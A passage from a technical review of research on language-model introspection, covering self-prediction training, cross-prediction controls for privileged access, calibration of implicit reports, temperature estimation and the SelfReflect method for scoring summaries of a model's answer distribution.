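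Binder and colleagues did not test this possibility directly, but the cross-prediction result limits how much it can explain. Dividing probability among several animals would also have helped GPT-4o when it was uncertain about Llama's answers, yet its MAD was still 21.3, so general uncertainty about animal lists is evidently not enough to produce an MAD of 8.7. That would also require information about which animals Llama is almost equally likely to name on a particular prompt, and the self-trained Llama seems to have had more of that information than GPT-4o.

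### The second and third most likely behaviours

Binder and colleagues also calculated separate scores for the most likely, second most likely and third most likely second characters:

| Rank of the behaviour | GPT-4o | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| Second most likely | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Third most likely | 3.8 | 3.4 |

They conclude that the models' reports reflect alternatives that never appeared as training labels. If the models had learned only to name the most likely property, they would have given the alternatives a probability of zero, and the reports would not have risen and fallen with the actual probabilities.

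The scores in the last two rows are low partly because the probabilities are small. If the actual probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, a model that always reports the most likely behaviour is wrong by 20 points on the first, 15 on the second and only 5 on the third. A score of 3.8 for the third most likely behaviour may therefore be little better than a model would get by ignoring it. A comparison with untrained or cross-trained models would help, but Binder and colleagues give scores by rank only for the self-trained models.

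The top row is also a reason for caution, because GPT-4o's reports of its most likely second character were off by an average of 22.1 points even though it had been trained to predict this behaviour. The 12.5 in the earlier table is lower because it covers all of the model's second characters, including the many with small probabilities.

When the paper came out, a reader argued in an online discussion that the results should not be called well calibrated, because the reports moved in the right general direction but some points were close and others far off. The reader added that the trained GPT-4o's curve was almost identical to the untrained model's for behaviours with a probability of 40% or less. One of the researchers agreed that the calibration was not perfect, but found it notable that the reports were also calibrated for the second and third most likely responses, which the model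 had not seen in training.

The reply does not fully answer the objection. Most second and third choices have probabilities below 40%, so if the reader's description of the curve is right, GPT-4o was about as accurate on these answers before self-prediction training as after it. Its reports could still be accurate, but the training would not be the reason. The evidence that training improved calibration for unlikely answers is therefore weak for GPT-4o, and the scores by rank are inconclusive for Llama.

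Binder and colleagues also tested only implicit reports. They did not ask the trained models to state a probability, such as a 70% chance of "a", so their result does not show that the models could.

### Longer responses and other kinds of self-knowledge

The models did well mainly on properties that depend on the first few tokens of a response. GPT-4o predicted the first character of its response with 58.4% accuracy, the second with 49.3% and the third with 38.7%. For words, the drop was much steeper:

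| Trained model | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 70B | 67.3% | 12.2% | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 11.3% | 3.1% |

Later words are harder to guess because they depend on the words before them. But GPT-4o also failed to beat the most-common-answer baseline on the third word, so the larger number of possible answers doesn't fully explain its errors.

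In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of much longer responses: the main character's name in a 500-word detective story, the length of a paragraph about photosynthesis, and whether their review of a film would be positive or negative. Most models did no better than the baseline. Binder and colleagues think that predicting these properties requires a model to work through too many tokens in one forward pass. The detective's name may depend on an opening sentence that the model has not yet written, and at temperature 1 that sentence could be different every time.

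The wording of a question can also make the baseline difficult to beat. For the photosynthesis paragraph, the choices were 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20 words, and more than 20. If nearly all of a model's paragraphs are longer than 20 words, always choosing the last option is almost always correct, and self-prediction can hardly do better. This can't explain the failure to predict a character's name.

Binder and colleagues left these properties out of their main evaluation because they wanted to compare how well models predict themselves and each other, and a property that no model can predict is useless for that comparison. The average accuracy of 49.4% therefore comes from questions they chose partly for being predictable.

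Binder and colleagues also tested whether the training improved other forms of self-knowledge in GPT-4o. The trained model scored 0.48 on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, compared with 0.47 before training. A control version of GPT-4o, which was trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, scored 0.49. The only clear improvement was on a token-prediction task, where the trained model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 and the control stayed at 0.26. They note that this task is very similar to the training itself.

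Training GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character or first word, gave it no significant advantage in predicting whether its answers would be correct, or whether a misleading hint or the question "Are you sure?" would change them. All three versions of GPT-4o were between 47% and 55% accurate on these tests. Training directly on such questions worked better. Binder and colleagues report in the preprint that Llama 70B, after training on examples of its own tendency to give way to users, predicted this behaviour with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%, although GPT-4o predicted Llama just as well.

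The researchers later finetuned a self-trained model on ordinary answers from another model. They used only 1,000 examples because larger amounts made models lose their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction examples into the new data would help models keep that ability.

### Later experiments

No published study appears to have repeated the calibration experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Repeating it would require training a model only on its temperature-zero answers and then comparing the probabilities of its reports with those of its behaviour. Later studies have trained models to report on themselves, but each differs from this design in at least one important respect.

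*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* comes closest to this report's question with a task called FEATURE-RATE. A model sees a prompt and states the probability that its response would have a certain feature, such as a keyword. It can write out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers then sample the model's responses to the prompt and count how many have the feature.

In one example, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use any of a list of built-in functions when writing a short Python program. It answered 92%, reasoning that most programmers would use `max()` for this problem. Only one of its five sampled programs used a function on the list. The other four wrote out the comparison by hand, an alternative the model had mentioned but treated as unlikely. Five samples give only a rough estimate, but if the true rate were 92%, a result this low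 would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of five. The model reasoned from how people normally solve the problem, which can be a bad guide to what a particular model does. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

The same researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give replies that earn higher rewards, to improve several kinds of self-prediction. Overall scores rose in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training set. For tasks that ask for a probability, the reward depends on how close the model's figure is to the measured rate. The training data therefore contain the frequencies that Binder and colleagues' labels lacked. A model that becomes calibrated after this kind of training may simply have learned from those frequencies,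 so its calibration would not be surprising in the way the 2024 result was.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. During training, the models answered yes or no to claims drawn from experiments on unexpected behaviours, most of which occurred in response to real users' prompts. Accuracy improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on a separate test in which the researchers planted a hint in the prompt. The training transferred more broadly than in Binder and colleagues' study, perhaps because the examples were more varied. But the correct answer was "yes" for large changes in behaviour and "no" for small ones, so the models did not have to report how likely an answer was.

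A model may also learn to answer questions about itself without any self-prediction examples. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to respond to 500 questions with labels chosen at random from a set of 50. They then asked it what the first or second word of its response was likely to be. Its predictions improved even though it had never trained on questions of this type. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to connect each prompt with its label, then giving the same label when asked about its response to that prompt. For the first word, the model could also get the right label by responding to the prompt directly. The result suggests that ordinary finetuning can make self-reports more accurate, but it doesn't test whether the model can work out a separate property of its answer.

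Other researchers have trained models to report the causes of their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that finetuned two models to have random preferences, defined as weights on the considerations in a decision. The models then had to report those weights in a separate conversation. After more finetuning on examples of accurate reports, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.74 for one model and 0.75 for the other in areas the examples had not covered. For preferences the models had before the experiment, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

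This is evidence that training on accurate self-reports can generalize beyond letters and words. However, the reported values can have large errors even when the correlation is high. The review also repeats the original researchers' own concern that finetuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later recalls without examining how it makes a decision. A stored fact would be less useful in Binder and colleagues' calibration test, where the right probabilities change with every list of animals.

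A model trained to report an internal signal, such as the activity of one of its neurons, may instead learn to guess the value from the words in the prompt. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers replaced the signal with a random value during training and rewarded the model for reporting the new value, so the words in the prompt no longer indicated the right answer. These models generalized better to unfamiliar inputs, although they still could not report some of their natural signals. Binder and colleagues did not replace signals this way, so a model could have reduced its errors on their examples by learning which letters usually follow certain kinds of prompt. Only the comparison with cross-trained models indicates that it learned more than that.

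## Whether the match requires privileged access

Llama 70B could have learned everything it needed for its self-reports from its training examples, or it could have had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outside model cannot use. Binder and colleagues test for this with cross-trained models, which learn from the same examples as the model they predict. If a model predicts itself better than the cross-trained model does, and the cross-trained model could learn just as much from the examples, then the first model must be using information that the examples do not contain.

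By the same logic, they define a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" fails this test because a model can learn it from its training data or its prompt. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might be introspective if the training data included no corrections of the model's multiplication. If it included many, another model could draw the same conclusion from them. The definition excludes certain sources of knowledge but doesn't specify how the model gets its information.

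### Cross-prediction accuracy

A comparison in one direction would not be enough, because Llama might simply be better than GPT-4o at questions of this kind. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model to predict the other. These are the accuracies at temperature 0 on the held-out datasets:

| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
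| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) | 12.8 points |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both gaps. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and it disappeared on the kinds of task used in training. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out an answer and extract a property from it in one step.

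GPT-4o might also have needed more examples to learn another model's habits than Llama needed to learn its own. To test this, Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. The paper does not explain why GPT-4o reached 35.2% on Llama in this test and only 31.8% in the main one. With the higher figure, Llama's advantage is about 13 points instead of 17.

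The plateau shows that more examples of the same kind would not have helped, but GPT-4o may still have known less about Llama than the argument requires. Under the definition, the second model should have the first model's training data. GPT-4o instead had examples of Llama's behaviour, which Binder and colleagues assume are roughly as useful. These examples contained no probabilities and none of Llama's original training text. The wording could also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because the questions asked what "you" would answer when the correct reply was Llama's answer. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and they mention early experiments that support that expectation.

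Self-prediction does not always beat cross-prediction. GPT-4o was just as accurate as Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after "Are you sure?" Karvonen and colleagues also found no self-advantage when two small models predicted the effects of edits to a prompt. These results make the gaps in the table more informative, because they show that a model is not automatically better at answering questions about itself. They also suggest that the advantage depends on the behaviour. Another model may be able to learn from examples how Llama responds to pressure, but the next animal Llama would name after a particular list is much harder to infer.

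### Predicting behaviour that has changed

If self-prediction training only stores facts about a model's old answers, the model's reports should become outdated when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed some of its answers to other prompts. For example, if a model that used to answer "Somalia" now answers "China", the second character it should report changes from "o" to "h". The new training data contained no hypothetical questions, so it gave GPT-4o no examples of updated reports.

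On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's reports matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The result held when Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts so that the old and new behaviour were equally easy to guess. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

This result counts against stored labels as the main source of the reports. It is weaker evidence that another model could not have predicted the change as well, because Binder and colleagues did not give a second model the same 1,000 answers and ask it to try. They argue that another model's behaviour would probably shift differently on unseen prompts, and they call the evidence indirect. GPT-4o's reports would also have followed its new behaviour if it had learned to treat the hypothetical questions as ordinary ones, because the same altered network would produce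 both replies.

### Answering the question instead of predicting the answer

When the paper came out, readers suggested in online discussions that a finetuned model may ignore a question's hypothetical wording. For example, it may read "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the third letter of your answer?" as "What is the third letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?" The model then picks a country and gives its third letter, without predicting anything about itself. Llama would still beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers, because the list has no correct continuation and Llama will tend to pick the same country whether the question is hypothetical or direct. This could also explain the poor results before finetuning, if the hypothetical wording confuses models until training teaches them to ignore it.

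One reader compared this to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models would probably agree with each other more than with the logistic ones, but that wouldn't mean linear regression introspects.

The researchers replied that the two questions need different answers. The model outputs "Honduras" when asked for the country but must output "n" when asked for the third letter of its answer, so the second question takes an extra internal step. They accepted that the words "if you were asked" might not matter. The readers thought the extra step was ordinary multi-step reasoning, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". The researchers replied that the intermediate facts differ, because any capable model can learn who the 42nd president was, but GPT-4o could not work out which country Llama would name,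 even after training on Llama's behaviour. They also denied that the advantage was obvious in advance, since before finetuning only Llama 70B and GPT-4o gave self-predictions that fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour.

This reply defends privileged access well in the narrow sense. A model that ignores the hypothetical wording still uses information that the outsider lacks, namely whatever in its own network makes it choose "Honduras". But the reply does not show that the model treats "Honduras" as a fact about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly accepts that a model which simulates its own answer has privileged access, but for introspection it also requires second-order computation, in which the model internally represents its own states as well as using them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the self-prediction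 advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts, and denies that this demonstrates explicit awareness of its own processing.

An experiment could separate the two readings by using prompts where the model's response contains more than the bare answer. If Llama replied, "The next country is Honduras," the third letter of its response would be "e", while the third letter of the country's name is "n". Binder and colleagues told models to output only the answer, so the correct reply was nearly always the same under both readings.

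The calibration results also don't show whether the match requires privileged access. In the earlier animal example, a model that reads the hypothetical question as "What is the second letter of an animal?" should still answer "a" about 70% of the time, because it draws on the same probabilities. A reader illustrated this point with a black box that outputs random whole numbers. Anyone can estimate how often the last digit is 7 by running the box many times, without knowing how it works, but describing the distribution without running the box requires knowledge about it.

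Calibration on the unchosen answers is therefore evidence that the model doesn't work only from its single most likely animal, but it is not evidence that the model is predicting itself. Asking the model to state a probability would be a better test, because it cannot answer "How likely is it that your answer's second letter would be 'a'?" by naming a letter. Binder and colleagues did not collect such reports.

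### Models that resemble each other

The regression analogy leads to a more general problem. Models with similar training tend to give similar answers, and every model is most similar to itself. If a model's reports fit the behaviour of similar models better than that of dissimilar ones, they will usually fit its own behaviour best, even if it has no privileged access.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that measures similarity directly. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and did not finetune any of them. Some were almost identical, such as versions of the OLMo-2 model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Song and colleagues compared two measures for each model:

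- The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives to two strings, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that is nearly the same.
- The prompted measure comes from a question about the strings, such as which is the better English sentence. It is the difference between the log-probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". When both sentences appear in one prompt, the researchers average over both orders.

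They then correlated model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They reasoned that if prompted answers give a model special access to its own probabilities, its correlation with itself should be higher than its similarity to other models would predict. They call this extra correlation a same-model effect.

In their grammar experiment, they analysed the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs that produced enough disagreement among the models. Models usually chose the right sentence both when prompted and when their preferences were measured directly from their probabilities. But the two methods often disagreed about which pairs were difficult, and the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25. A model's prompted answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a version trained from a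 different random start. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 lower.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. Nonsense and random words have no correct continuation, so a model could not match its own probabilities just by picking the right answer. The researchers again found no same-model effect, even when they looked only at the largest models.

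The missing effect is weaker evidence against access than it first appears. Suppose a model's prompted answers come from its own probabilities plus random error. Then their correlation with another model's probabilities is

$$r(\text{prompted}_A, \text{direct}_B) = r(\text{prompted}_A, \text{direct}_A) \times r(\text{direct}_A, \text{direct}_B)$$

If the model's correlation with itself is 0.20, its correlation with a model of similarity 0.5 will be 0.10, and with a model of similarity 0.9 it will be 0.18. These points lie on a straight line that reaches 0.20 at a similarity of 1, so the model's correlation with itself is no higher than the line predicts, even though it is reading its own probabilities. This is an inference from the design, not a result in the paper.

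The direction of the deviation is more useful. In both experiments, models matched themselves less well than the overall trend predicted. A model that read its own probabilities with random error would fall on the trend line, so the deviation suggests that the prompted answers came mostly from knowledge the models share. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model paired with itself always has a similarity of 1, and a slight bend in the trend near 1 would produce the same deviation.

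Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they finetuned their models and did not control for similarity beyond giving both models the same examples. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, so GPT-4o could be bad at predicting Llama because the two models behave differently. Whether this undermines the earlier result depends on what privileged access means. For Binder and colleagues, the advantage can come from a model's resemblance to itself, since another model can't reproduce its behavior from examples. Song and colleagues want evidence that a model can predict itself better than a very similar model can. That standard gets harder to meet as the other model becomes more similar, and it is impossible to meet with an exact copy, which would make the same predictions.

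Song and colleagues also asked different questions. They asked models that had not been trained for the task about sentences and words, not about what the models would output. According to the readers' objection, Llama was really answering questions like these. In the grammar experiment, the models' answers to such questions agreed only weakly with their own probabilities. So even if finetuning taught Llama to ignore the hypothetical wording, the close match between its reports and its behaviour was not guaranteed.

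### Answers that can be predicted from the input

A model's report may seem to depend on its internal state even when the words in the prompt are enough to produce it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) investigates this by re-examining two tasks in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity.

The first comes from a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues. The researchers had a model read sentences about people's actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and measured its internal activity along a chosen direction. They labelled each sentence by whether the value was high or low, then showed the model some labelled sentences and had it predict the labels of new ones. Llama-3.1-8B did this well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

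Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the same labels from only the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the network processes the text. When the labels came from the main directions of variation in the model's activity, the probes were at least as accurate as the model. In another version, the labels came from a direction related to whether an action was ethical. The researchers broke the link to ethics by shuffling the original labels before choosing the direction. The new labels still described the model's internal activity, but the model's accuracy on them fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

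The second task concerns conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims, such as a text that gives Rome as the capital of France. A score called Belief Dominance measures how strongly each answer is represented inside the model, and the model has to predict whether the score falls into the first, second or third of three groups. Here the probes saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no information about the conflict:

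| Model and answer scored | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the "France" and "Rome" type of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

If a probe matches a model's accuracy, the task does not require privileged access, but the model could still have used its internal state. The model's failure on shuffled labels is stronger evidence that it relied on clues in the text, because shuffling removed those clues. But the model may have failed because the new direction was too arbitrary to learn from a few examples.

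The paper also examines a task in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask if it notices. This tests privileged access, since the alteration leaves no trace in the prompt. However, two models that could detect such alterations also reported them when researchers had only told the models, in the prompt, that they were obsessed with some topic. When the models could choose between an internal alteration and the prompt as the explanation, they couldn't tell which was correct. They may have detected something unusual without knowing that it was internal.

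None of these experiments involved predicting a model's own answers, so they do not refute Binder and colleagues' result. Cross-prediction already includes a more demanding version of the same control. GPT-4o saw every prompt that Llama saw, had thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour, and could use the meaning of the text in ways a linear probe cannot. It still predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself, which suggests that the prompts and examples were not enough, at least for GPT-4o. The objection is stronger for behaviours such as giving way to "Are you sure?", which GPT-4o predicted as well as Llama did.

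### Estimating the sampling temperature

The correct self-report depends on the sampling temperature, so whether models can tell their own temperature matters for self-calibration. This question has led to a dispute about what counts as introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately weak definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. By this standard, they reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, which included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, but accept some of its estimates of its temperature. When they told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it had a temperature setting and asked whether it was high or low, it correctly inferred a low setting from the consistency of its own replies.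 Asked the same question at a high temperature, it denied having such a setting.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could make this inference from the text. They compare it to a person who wakes up, looks at a temperature reading that someone took while they slept, and concludes that they have a fever. On their definition, an introspective process must give more reliable information about an internal state than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less.

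One study tested two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second test, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than chance.

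These results weaken the case even on Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because a report that follows the word "crazy" has little causal connection to the temperature. They are weaker evidence on whether models have access to their probabilities. A program applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so the setting affects the network only through the tokens already chosen. A model could have perfect access to its scores but be unable to detect the temperature before it starts writing.

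An implicit report can nevertheless adjust to the temperature automatically, because the setting also applies to replies to the hypothetical question. If the letter probabilities are 70% "a" and 30% "e" at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the report to about 84% "a", since 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84. In the animal example, the actual probability of "a" rises to 80%. The report stays close to the actual probability without the model needing information about its temperature, whereas a percentage written as text, such as "70%", is not rescaled automatically.

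The compute-based definition also creates a problem for Binder and colleagues' result. An outsider who wants the second letter of Llama's answer can give Llama the original prompt and read the reply. This takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question and should be far more reliable than a report that is right 48.5% of the time. On a strict reading, Llama's self-prediction would then not count as introspection, although Song and colleagues cite the study as evidence of privileged self-access. The disagreement arises because Binder and colleagues give the outsider records of past behaviour, while the compute-based definition also appears to let the outsider run the model on the prompt in question.

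### Accurate reports and privileged access

A self-report can match behaviour without any privileged access. A program that samples a model a thousand times and prints the frequencies would report the model's output distribution very accurately, using only what any observer can see. A model can also describe itself accurately because it resembles other models. If it has read that language models usually answer "heads" when asked to flip a coin, it may correctly predict that it will do the same. In a similar result for behaviour rates, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-descriptions had a correlation with their own behaviour only 0.02 higher than with other models' behaviour.

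Privileged access can also exist without a calibrated report. If only Llama can identify its most likely second letter, and it gives that letter every time, it has access to information that outsiders lack, but its implicit report leaves out the alternatives. GPT-4o showed a milder version of this. It predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it, but its reported probabilities for its most likely second character were off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

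Other evidence for privileged access comes from models' explanations of themselves rather than from answer probabilities. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finetuned models to predict a target model's internal workings, such as the effect of changing its activity or removing part of its input. A model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the other model was more capable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped outside predictors more than explanations by models from other families did. Some of that advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write any. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes from such results and the negative ones that privileged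 access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

An experiment can show that calibration depends on privileged access only if it compares a self-trained model's calibration with that of an equally informed outsider. Llama had a much lower MAD than GPT-4o when both predicted Llama's second characters, which is evidence of this kind. A more demanding test would take two versions of OLMo-2 with different random starts and train both on records of the first version's behaviour. If the second version were almost as well calibrated as the first, the self-trained model's advantage would come mainly from training that the two share. If it were much worse, the difference would have to come from something specific to the model making the report.

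## Untrained models asked to describe their answer distributions

Binder and colleagues tested only implicit reports. Other researchers have asked models with no training in self-prediction for stated reports, in prose or percentages. Most of these reports match the models' behaviour poorly. Some describe something other than the model's own outputs, such as the opinions of a human population, so they are not self-reports.

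### Scoring a description written in prose

Suppose a user asks a model who the first Australian prime minister was. In 50 samples, the model usually names Edmund Barton but sometimes names "Edmund Deakin", a mix-up with Alfred Deakin, the second prime minister. A good report of these answers would be "It was probably Edmund Barton, but it could have been Edmund Deakin." To score that report, researchers need a way to compare one sentence with 50 answers.

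In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, begin with what a summary is for. Someone who has read it should be able to predict the model's next answer as well as someone who has read the sampled answers. If $A$ is the set of sampled answers, $S$ the summary and $B$ a new answer, an ideal summary satisfies

$$p(B \mid S) = p(B \mid A)$$

A summary that leaves out Deakin fails because it makes the reader too sure of Barton. One that adds a name the model never gives also fails. Predicting whole answers is difficult, so the researchers hide one word at a time and have a second model, the judge, fill the gap. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal if it leads to the same predictions as the samples for every hidden word. The procedure is as follows:

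1. Sample 50 answers to the question, and separately have the model write its summary.
2. Sample a new answer at temperature 1 and hide a word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
3. Show the judge the question, the summary and the incomplete answer, and record the probabilities it gives to the missing word.
4. Repeat this with the 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
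5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Average it over the hidden words, 50 new answers per question and 1,000 questions per dataset.

In symbols, with $B_i$ for the hidden word, $B_{-i}$ for the rest of the answer, $q$ for the question and $p_J$ for the judge's probabilities, the score is

$$m = \mathbb{E}\left[W_1\big(p_J(B_i \mid q, S, B_{-i}),\ p_J(B_i \mid q, A, B_{-i})\big)\right]$$

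$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, weighted by how far it moves. A perfect score is zero. In the researchers' example, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after reading the summary, and 78% and 18% after reading the samples. If all different words count as equally far apart, $W_1$ equals the total variation distance, which is about 0.1 here.

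Kirchhof and colleagues checked the metric on summaries of known quality. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read sets of sampled answers and write good summaries, as well as bad ones in the same style with key facts altered. The metric scored the good summary better in 98.77% of pairs. It also scored good summaries better than "almost-good" ones, which contained no errors but left out some possibilities and details, in 93.20% of pairs. A language model that simply rated each summary did about as well on the first test but was right in only 47% of pairs on the second, slightly below chance.

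The metric is less sensitive to probabilities than to missing or false answers. When one summary gave percentages and another joined the same options with "or", the one with percentages scored better 80% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate the true distance between a summary's percentages and the frequencies of the sampled answers. The metric's rank correlation with this distance was 0.65 on individual questions, and its averages over the whole dataset put the types of summary in the correct order. Averaged over thousands of questions, the metric is therefore a good way to compare methods, but its score on a single question is weak evidence of whether a model got its own probabilities right.

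### A plain answer beats a description

The researchers tested 20 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters in most cases, on factual questions from three datasets. None is among the strongest models of 2026. For each of 16 conventional models, they compared a prompt asking for a summary of all possible answers with a second prompt that also asked the model to reason about the possibilities first. The other four were reasoning models, which always reasoned before summarizing. The baseline was the model's ordinary temperature-zero answer, with no mention of alternatives. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000, with lower scores better:

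| Model | Plain answer | Description | Description after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | – | 104 | 89 |

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no model could beat its plain answer by describing its distribution without help. In their results, however, three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer improved slightly, by one or two points. None of the larger models gained a full point, and several scored much worse.

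The plain answer is a strong baseline because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so on 50% of questions and Gemma 3 27B on 71%. On those questions the model has no alternatives to describe, so a prompt that asks for all the possibilities encourages it to add false ones. The averages include these questions, so they don't show how well models describe their alternatives when their answers do vary.

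A closer look at Qwen2.5 72B helps with this. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify whether the model's sampled answers agreed and whether its summary, written after reasoning, named one possibility or several:

| | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers agree | 18% | 36% |
| Sampled answers differ | 7% | 39% |

They say that the model listed alternatives almost regardless of whether it had any, but the table suggests a weak relationship. The summary named several answers in 67% of cases where the samples agreed (36 of 54) and in 85% of cases where they differed (39 of 46). The model seems to have had some information about when its answers would vary, but far too little for a user to rely on.

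### Why reasoning did not help

A model that reasons about a question looks for answers that could be right. It might write "it could also be Melbourne" while thinking about the capital of Australia, even if it would never give Melbourne as its answer. Writing down a candidate doesn't show how often the model would output it. The reasoning models' summaries had this problem. They listed possibilities as instructed, but these did not match the answers the models gave when sampled.

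Listing extra candidates made the text slightly more likely to include the correct answer but a worse description of the model's behaviour. A language-model judge found the correct answer in 74.1% of the summaries Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning, compared with 71.3% of its plain answers. This pattern would result if the model listed answers that might be correct instead of answers it might give.

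The prompts may have encouraged that reading, because *SelfReflect* describes them as asking for all possible answer options. Different wording could help, although the researchers say they tried their best to optimize the prompts.

They also collected 10,000 good summaries and finetuned Qwen3 8B to write similar ones. The model improved on the questions it had trained on, but not on new questions from the same dataset or a different one, which suggests that it had memorized individual summaries. Binder and colleagues' models did generalize to new questions, but most of them were much larger, and they reported only one short property of an answer. These two results do not show whether model size or the kind of report made the difference.

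### Sampling first and then summarizing

The method that worked was to sample the model 10 or 20 times, put the answers into its prompt and ask it to summarize them. With 20 samples, all 20 models except the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored better than with a plain answer. On a separate set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its own samples scored 88, about the same as people's summaries of its answers, which scored 90.

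This works because the model only has to summarize answers it can read in the prompt. If 14 of 20 answers name Barton, the model can count them and needs no other information about itself. In Comșa and Shanahan's example, Gemini inferred its temperature from its own replies in much the same way. Any other model could write the same summary from those answers, so an accurate summary is not evidence of privileged access.

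That doesn't matter much to a user who only wants an accurate description. The method took an average of 4.5 seconds per question with 20 samples, compared with 1.6 seconds for a direct description. With ten samples, it took 3.7 seconds and scored almost as well. Even 20 samples often miss rare answers.

### Predicting the result of one's own reasoning

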